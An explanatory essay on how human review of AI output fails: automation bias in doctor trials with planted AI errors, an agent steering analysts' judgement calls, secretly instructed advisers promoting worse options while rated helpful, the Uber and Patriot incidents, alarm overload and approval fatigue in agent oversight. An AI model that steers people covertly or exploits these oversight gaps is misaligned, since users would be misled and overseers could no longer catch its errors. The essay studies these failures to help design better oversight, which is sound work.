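When a radiologist has to approve an AI program's result, her approval protects patients only if she rejects wrong results. She may fail to do so because she accepts the program's answer without looking for evidence herself, which is called automation bias. She may study the evidence but start from the program's answer and adjust too little, which is called anchoring. Or she may choose carefully from the program's list of options when the list omits the best one. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. For example, a warning that the AI is unsure doesn't add the missing option to the list.

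### Trained doctors and planted errors

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study in which researchers planted an error in the AI advice given to doctors in Pakistan. The doctors read about a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited results from an electrical test of her muscles that the doctors had never received.

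In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors got suggestions without errors, and the other half got suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases.

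The doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% and 76.1% for those whose suggestions included planted errors. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If that advice helped both groups equally, the faulty suggestions lowered the share of right diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they appeared.

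Bihorac points out that every doctor took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, did measure unaided performance. In that study, 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked alone.

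In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a diagnostic AI. The result shows how doctors respond to wrong advice, but not how many patients that advice would harm in practice.

### An AI that slowly breaks down

A program that has worked well for months can also start to fail, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the patients it is used for. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors) each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations.

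The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had arranged for it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. While the AI was good, participants did worse than the AI alone. Once it got worse, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

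Participants rejected many of the wrong recommendations. There were only two possible answers, so every correct answer in the last ten recordings was an override, and participants overrode the AI in 58% of those cases. Their accuracy in the first ten implies that they overrode it in at most 29% of cases. Most participants disagreed with the AI far more often by the end, yet few concluded that it was failing. A hospital would have had a clearer warning from counting overrides than from asking its doctors.

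The likely reason is that the participants doubted themselves. Half of them recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. Their confidence in those first answers fell during the experiment, although the answers were no less accurate. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

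The experiment fit a breakdown into 40 recordings, always in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. In a real clinic, a fault might be subtler and doctors would be busier. Experience made no measurable difference, but the experiment included only 11 experienced doctors, so it could have missed one.

### Options that the AI has framed

An AI can steer a doctor by leaving out information, even if the doctor catches every false statement it makes. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) treats this as a separate way for people to lose control. Its model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree. A coalition is minimal if it needs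 every member. In a clinic where the AI proposes and a radiologist must approve, neither can call a woman back alone, so they form a minimal coalition.

AI can reduce people's power in this model in three ways: fewer people may hold deciding roles, AI systems may gain deciding power of their own, or AI systems may shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. The third, called "AI agenda control", is the hardest to see from outside because the approval procedure stays the same. Suppose a doctor prefers watching and waiting to drug A, and drug A to drug B. If the AI offers only the two drugs, she will choose drug A. She rejects one option and signs the decision, but she would have chosen to watch and wait if the AI had offered it.

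MIT CISR's work on decision rights also treats framing as a separate step, dividing a decision into framing, acting and learning. RAND's model explains how control over the framing can decide the result, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop tests for this effect.

A trial by Anthropic comes close to such a test. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts who specialise in working out causes from data. The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, assessing an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, and then had to recommend either offering the service to every farm or ending it.

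Before they could recommend anything, they had to make four decisions for which experts could defend either option. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes them. The analysts had to choose:

- whether to measure crops per hectare or crops per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms by their adjusted levels of output or by how output changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
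- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each decision, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers told the agent to argue honestly and to switch if the data clearly went against the option it favoured.

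The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. However, in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view yet.

When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent at all, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A written justification can therefore look like evidence of independent judgement even when its arguments came from the AI.

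The agent had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if their agent favoured it, but a gap that large could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). The four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But the result fits the RAND model, because an agent that shapes the estimate has little need to influence the conclusion directly.

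The analysts did not necessarily make mistakes, since both options were defensible each time and someone with no strong view may sensibly accept a reasonable suggestion. The analyses done with AI were also much sounder in other respects. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Many organisations would accept some steering in exchange for that improvement, but they may not have to, because an agent could write sound code and still set out both sides of a judgement call.

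The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, used a single task with invented data, and chose analysts who knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Still, when the researchers ran the agent without telling it to take sides, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same agent, they may reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent confirmation.

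User satisfaction won't reveal that an AI is steering people's decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones, yet 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful.

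### When people do catch the errors

People do sometimes override a program's output when it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate, with the help of a program that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault fed the program wrong information about some families, so it displayed wrong scores. The researchers calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

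The workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had reasons to disagree that did not depend on the faulty calculation. The participants who listened to heart sounds had only the recording and a few facts about the patient.

Having information that the algorithm lacks does not guarantee good overrides, though. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had such information, and most still did worse than the algorithm. The hotline workers may have had an easier job, because a score based on wrong data can clash visibly with the family's file, while a working program's ordinary mistakes are harder to tell from its successes. The hotline study also compared overrides with the corrected scores, not with what later happened to the children. It is good evidence that people can resist faulty output, but it doesn't show that their overrides were right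 on the whole.

### Answering before the AI does

The most common proposal is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, recommends the practice to doctors and asks developers to build it into their software. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

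The 2026 experiments with doctors are less encouraging. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, the answer-first group was right only 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 65% for the other group. The answer-first group's initial answers were no worse than before, but its members often gave up right answers. The gap may not appear again, since it rests on ten recordings with mismatched pictures, but answering first clearly did not protect these participants.

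Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared 27 American doctors who saw an AI's opinion before giving their own with 43 who gave their own first. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work as a partner. In both groups, it then compared the doctor's opinion with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

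Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. This difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

That advantage makes sense if the AI's answer influences doctors more when they see it first, because this AI was usually right and scored 87% alone. The same influence would do harm if the AI were often wrong. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of those gains may come from taking a second look at the case.

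The AI also anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of likely diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's list. When a doctor tells the AI what she thinks and it agrees, it may therefore just be repeating her opinion. A clinic that wants two separate opinions should keep the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

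Staff may also skip the step of giving their own answer first. Six doctors, all in the group meant to answer before the AI, did not always follow the procedure, and some gave the AI the case without their own answer. Software can prevent this by hiding the AI's result until the doctor has entered an answer.

Requiring doctors to record their own answer before they see the AI's may be worthwhile, even though it has a poor track record of improving accuracy. The clinic can then count how often the AI changed a doctor's mind and, once it knows the patients' outcomes, how often the change was for the better. Without those initial answers, the clinic can't tell whether a doctor who agrees with the AI reached the same answer independently or adopted the AI's.

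### Evidence, explanations and warnings

The AI could also set out the evidence for and against each option and leave the recommendation to the person. The Anthropic trial gives some reason to expect this to help. According to KIberblick, the researchers traced the agent's influence to its arguing for only one option. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so a system that waits for people to ask will often show them only one side. The researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for every option or ask for the user's view first, though they tested neither design.

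Everett and colleagues' system listed supporting and conflicting evidence for each diagnosis, but it also gave the AI's own diagnoses, so the trial can't show what effect the evidence would have had alone. Withholding the AI's recommendation can also make decisions worse if the AI is right more often than the person. And whoever designs the display still decides which options appear on it. A doctor could add her own options before seeing the AI's list, so that the AI doesn't choose every option she considers.

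Explanations had mixed results in the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. In Jabbour's study, showing some clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the biased AI had relied on did little to restore their accuracy.

The case of the woman with drooping eyelids suggests why results vary. The AI's explanation for its wrong diagnosis cited a test that did not exist. This made the diagnosis sound better founded, but it also gave the doctors a claim they could have disproved by glancing at their notes. An explanation is probably most useful when it includes specific claims that the reviewer can compare with another source. A highlighted area on an X-ray is harder to check in this way, because a program can highlight the right place and still misread it. For judgement calls, Turner suggests having the AI explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

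The evidence for warning people about uncertain answers is stronger. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in its recommendations for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

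The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the warnings about particular cases, but the warnings seem more likely to have helped. Schlicker and colleagues gave participants a general figure without case-by-case warnings, and they suspect the figure increased trust in a failing system.

The benefit might be smaller in a hospital than in this trial. Three other models may easily spot an error that a researcher planted, but they may miss mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own if they make the same ones. The light would then turn green next to a wrong answer, and the doctor would have less reason to check it.

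### A second reviewer, or more time

Another remedy is a second reviewer, as in the double reading of mammograms. How much she adds depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who keeps 95% of the AI's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, and add a colleague who does exactly as well. Suppose that they make a yes-or-no decision in 1,000 cases, that the AI is right in 90% of them, and that one reviewer's mistakes don't make the other's any more likely:

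| | One reviewer | Two, and either can override | Two, and both must agree to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled | 45 | 88 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rescued | 30 | 51 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 86.3% | 90.7% |

If either reviewer can override the AI, they catch just over half of its errors but change even more right answers to wrong ones. If both must agree to override it, they do slightly better than the AI alone because they rarely make the same mistake, but 91 of the AI's 100 errors remain. A clinic that fears missed cancers far more than false alarms might still prefer the first rule. It could also send disagreements to a third reader.

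These figures assume independent reviewers, who are hard to find. A blurred image can mislead both radiologists. If the second can see the first one's decision, she may anchor on it, as the AI did on the doctors' lists. Two analysts who use the same AI agent may agree only because it steered them both. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's and, where possible, consult sources that the AI did not use.

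The simplest remedy, giving people more time, does little if they have nothing new to look at. Schlicker and colleagues let participants replay each recording as often as they liked, and their accuracy still fell when the AI's did. Time seems to help more when people use it to look something up. In the rheumatology trial that Yesil Science described, doctors who took a second look with ordinary search tools improved about as much as those who used an AI.

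Reviewers' time also costs money, so organisations may want to concentrate it on fewer decisions. According to KIberblick, the Anthropic researchers advise teams to settle which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for those. A bank could ask a loan officer to spend twenty minutes on each of ten unusual applications instead of two minutes on each of a hundred.

### What a reviewer needs

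However the approval process is designed, it is a real check only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same AI agent and the same data-science test, which a large American company uses in hiring, in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. People who handed more of the work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

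In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, IT之家 reports. The difference may lie in the type of decision, since an expert can catch a mistake in a calculation but has none to catch in a defensible choice. The analysts also knew little about farming, and knowing more might have given them their own reasons to prefer one measure of productivity. Reviewers need to know the subject of the decision as well as the method.

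Reviewers also need information that does not come from the AI. A radiologist should be able to open the patient's earlier images and medical history, and should look at the new image before the AI marks it. If she sees only the AI's summary, she can check only whether it makes sense.

Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the AI. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assumed, a radiologist has 72 seconds for each one. Agreeing with the AI takes one click, while overriding it may mean comparing old images and writing a reason. If the clinic plans its staffing as though she will nearly always agree, each override puts her behind schedule.

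The reviewer's decision must also take effect, and disagreeing with the AI should be no harder for her than agreeing with it. The hotline workers in Pennsylvania overrode wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor, so some extra effort does not stop people. But if only overrides need a written reason, approving becomes easier than overriding. The clinic can correct this by also asking for a short reason for a random sample of approvals.

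A screening clinic could meet these conditions with a fairly simple procedure. The radiologist looks at the new and earlier images and records whether to call the woman back. The AI, which has not seen her answer, then shows its own. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the images without seeing either answer, and the decision follows the majority. The clinic keeps a record of all the answers and slips in a few test cases with known errors.

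This procedure would take more of the radiologists' time than approving the AI's results, and doctors might follow good advice less often than if they saw the AI's answer first. It also can't catch a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI overlook, so the clinic still has to follow up with the women it sends home.

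## Supervising an AI that acts without waiting for approval

When an AI program sends a clinic's letters without waiting for approval, the radiologist on the loop has to notice a problem with a letter, understand it, decide what to do and act before the letter leaves. A human on the loop can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

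The time to act includes the machine's response time, such as the seconds a car needs to stop after the driver brakes.

Noticing is often the slowest step. Suppose the program holds each letter for two hours before sending it. The radiologist needs only a minute to read a letter and pull it, but if she opens the queue every three hours, some letters will go out before she has seen them. She could look more often, or the clinic could hold the letters until the next day, a delay that would matter little to most patients. Nobody can extend the deadline this way for a moving car or an incoming missile.

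### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

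| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, but the software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with the woman now where an attentive driver would look | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
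| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

At that speed, the car needed about two seconds of full braking to stop. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. An operator watching the road therefore had barely enough time to intervene. One who looked away for five seconds, or who relied on the car's alert, did not have enough, because the alert left only a fifth of a second to respond.

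The operator was streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and on an earlier pass along the same road she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause, but it also held that Uber had done too little about a predictable problem. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so operators had often seen the car drive without their help. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other.

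When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted the operator if she looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to her supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Some of these changes relied on the operator paying closer attention, but the braking would work even if she didn't.

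### Why people stop noticing

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had volunteers watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events over time the vigilance decrement.

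A more reliable AI can be harder to supervise. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. An operator whose car makes a mistake once a year, rather than every ten minutes, has less reason to keep watching because she mostly learns that nothing happens. When the car does make a mistake, she has to respond within seconds to something she may never have seen.

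People also have a weaker grasp of what is going on when they watch than when they do the work. Researchers call this grasp situation awareness, and it includes perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with software that took over different amounts of the work, and then made the software fail. Those who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide on their own. The researchers thought the main cause was the change from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. In the time test, the time to understand therefore grows as well as the time to notice.

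*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch that looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The researchers call the pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the software by how much each one automated, using the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, and checked whether people's results rose or fell with the rank. On a scale from −1 (more automation always went with worse results) to +1 (always with better results), performance scored +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to take over. Situation awareness also fell as automation increased, with a score of −0.29.

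The trade-off was sharpest between systems that only analyze information and systems that also choose the action. In six experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the score was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. An AI with a human on the loop always chooses the action, so it is the riskier kind. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four didn't test people after a breakdown. Another limitation is that most of the 18 experiments used students.

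Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve in the plant failed while the software helping the operators kept working, and more help from working software could well make a broken valve easier to handle. They added that only eight crews took part in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did rise with automation. These objections are reasonable but leave the question open for experienced professionals, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge. An organisation with expert supervisors can't assume that they will suffer as much as the students did. It would also be rash to assume that they will suffer less, since the experiment did not test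 a failure of the system they would be supervising.

### When most alarms are false

If people can't watch an AI all day, software can monitor it and raise an alarm. How useful this is depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are.

Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990). The supervisor gets about 209 alerts, of which only about 4% are real. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take her more than ten hours.

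A detector that caught every harmful action would hardly help with this, but one with fewer false alarms would:

| | Original detector | Catches all harmful actions | Flags 0.2% of harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| False alarms | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 5% | 31% |

After weeks of mostly false alarms, the supervisor may start to dismiss them quickly. If she recognises only half of the real alarms, she will stop four or five of the ten harmful actions, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate.

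The organisation could run every flagged action through a second detector before alerting anyone. If that detector were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would pass on about 8 of the 9 real alarms and only 4 of the 200 false ones. The supervisor would get 12 alerts a day, two-thirds of them real, but about one more harmful action a day would go unreported. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

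False alarms also help to explain the delay in the Tempe car. Uber's engineers worried that the software would detect hazards that weren't there and brake hard for no reason, so they made it wait for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert her during that second. The NTSB accepted that a brief wait might make technical sense in a system still under development. But the software was also designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. The design relied almost entirely on the operator but didn't warn her until it was too late.

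### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervisors have more time in air defence than in a car, but they may have much less information. The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

The case for automatic mode is speed. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. The crew had less time than that to respond, because the radar first had to detect the missile. According to the slides, failing to fire could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If both estimates are right, a crew might sensibly accept some mistaken launches.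 Waiting for approval is dangerous here, as it can be in the chaotic settings described earlier.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, gives his account of what went wrong. He says its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot batteries work lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the radar is more likely to mistake one object for another. Early studies that he worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but came to trust it after the system fired automatically at Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

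During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. The incidents killed three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, while the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. The two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 engagements, a rate of friendly fire that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

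After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired and destroyed the F-18.

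The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. His order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but here it bypassed the available human check. Situation awareness therefore has to include the state of the machine as well as the airspace. A safer design would have shown the mode next to the launcher control or required a separate command to fire.

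An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned colleagues in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, so he isn't a neutral witness, but others reached similar conclusions. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing that year recommended running the Patriot manually and said tests had already shown that it identified too few aircraft.

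When the general in charge of Army air defence training asked for help afterwards, he described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Manual operation would have given the crews a decision to make, but some of the nine missiles might have got through. Hawley says stopping a ballistic missile needs more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Reserving automatic mode for missiles would not have saved the F-18, because the radar had reported a missile. The crews needed better information about what they were shooting at, and some of the delay they feared would have been worth accepting.

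### How many systems can one person watch?

Much of the appeal of on-the-loop supervision is that one person can look after several machines, like the pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones. Robotics researchers estimate the limit from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can safely run without attention, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it when it needs her. While one machine runs unattended, she can deal with others, so the largest number she can handle is

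(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If each machine can run for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can supervise at most (9 + 1)/1 = 10 machines. But if she needs another minute to recall what each machine was doing, the interaction time doubles and the limit falls to (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5. A display that quickly reminds her could therefore let her supervise almost as many extra machines as a large improvement in the machines themselves would.

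Even 5.5 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that no two machines need the supervisor at once. In a simple queueing model of the easier case, which had a limit of 10, the times vary randomly around their averages. A machine that needs the supervisor then finds her busy with another one about 78% of the time if she has ten machines, and 39% of the time if she has five. Any wait uses up part of the time until harm, which may not matter for programs that draft reports but could be fatal with cars.

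The formula also treats each machine's problems as unrelated, but machines that run the same software can fail together, for example after a faulty update or in the first snow of winter. If five machines stop at once and one person needs two minutes to fix each, the last machine waits eight minutes for attention. Before an organisation decides how many machines to give one person, it should work out what would happen if many failed at once, as well as what happens on an ordinary day.

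### AI agents: approving or interrupting

AI agents can do harm much faster or much more slowly than a car. A command that deletes a database finishes before anyone can read it, while a bad edit to a program may do no harm until a company releases the program days later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at nearly a million actions that its models took for business customers and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People could in principle catch mistakes in the rest afterwards. But at that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take 80 that nobody can undo. A company needs to require approval for those actions in advance, block them automatically, or make them reversible, for example by keeping a backup.

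The same study found that people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does before it next stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

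Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise the agent rather than a loss of interest. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

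The figures fit that account, but also others. Someone who no longer approves actions has to interrupt to stop one, so interruptions would rise even if she paid no more attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions were probably useful, but the study doesn't show what share of the agent's harmful actions people caught. Nearly all the evidence on experienced users comes from software, which people can test before they release it. A lawyer or doctor may need as much skill to check an agent's work as to do it.

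The evidence against approving every step is stronger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure it, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with the agent and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks much like Mackworth's result, though the testers were approving actions and not just watching.

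People and the software together would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the software alone. The software blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people refused only six that it allowed. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default on its main subscription plans.

Anthropic makes the product and benefits if people let it run longer. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they probably took less care than they would at work. In real use, though, people approve 97% of such requests. The experiment compared people with software at approving single commands, but it did not test interruption. A person who has handed approval to the software may watch the agent closely or leave, and if she leaves, she is out of the loop regardless of how the mode is labeled in the settings menu.

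Where the time test allows it, interrupting may still be a better form of oversight than approving each action. A person who approves fifty commands one at a time may find each one reasonable even if the agent has misunderstood the task. Someone who follows the work as a whole is more likely to notice that it is going wrong. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. This suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. It doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully, since most single actions are harmless and people may reject a plan merely because they prefer another.

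The agent can also stop by itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. This reduces how much people have to notice themselves, but only for problems the agent recognises. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Designing agents for the people who supervise them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build agents makes people worse at supervising them. A user has to judge whether each step is safe while also trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that it will follow its plan. She also understands the work less as she does less of it herself, so her judgement is weakest when she has to take over.

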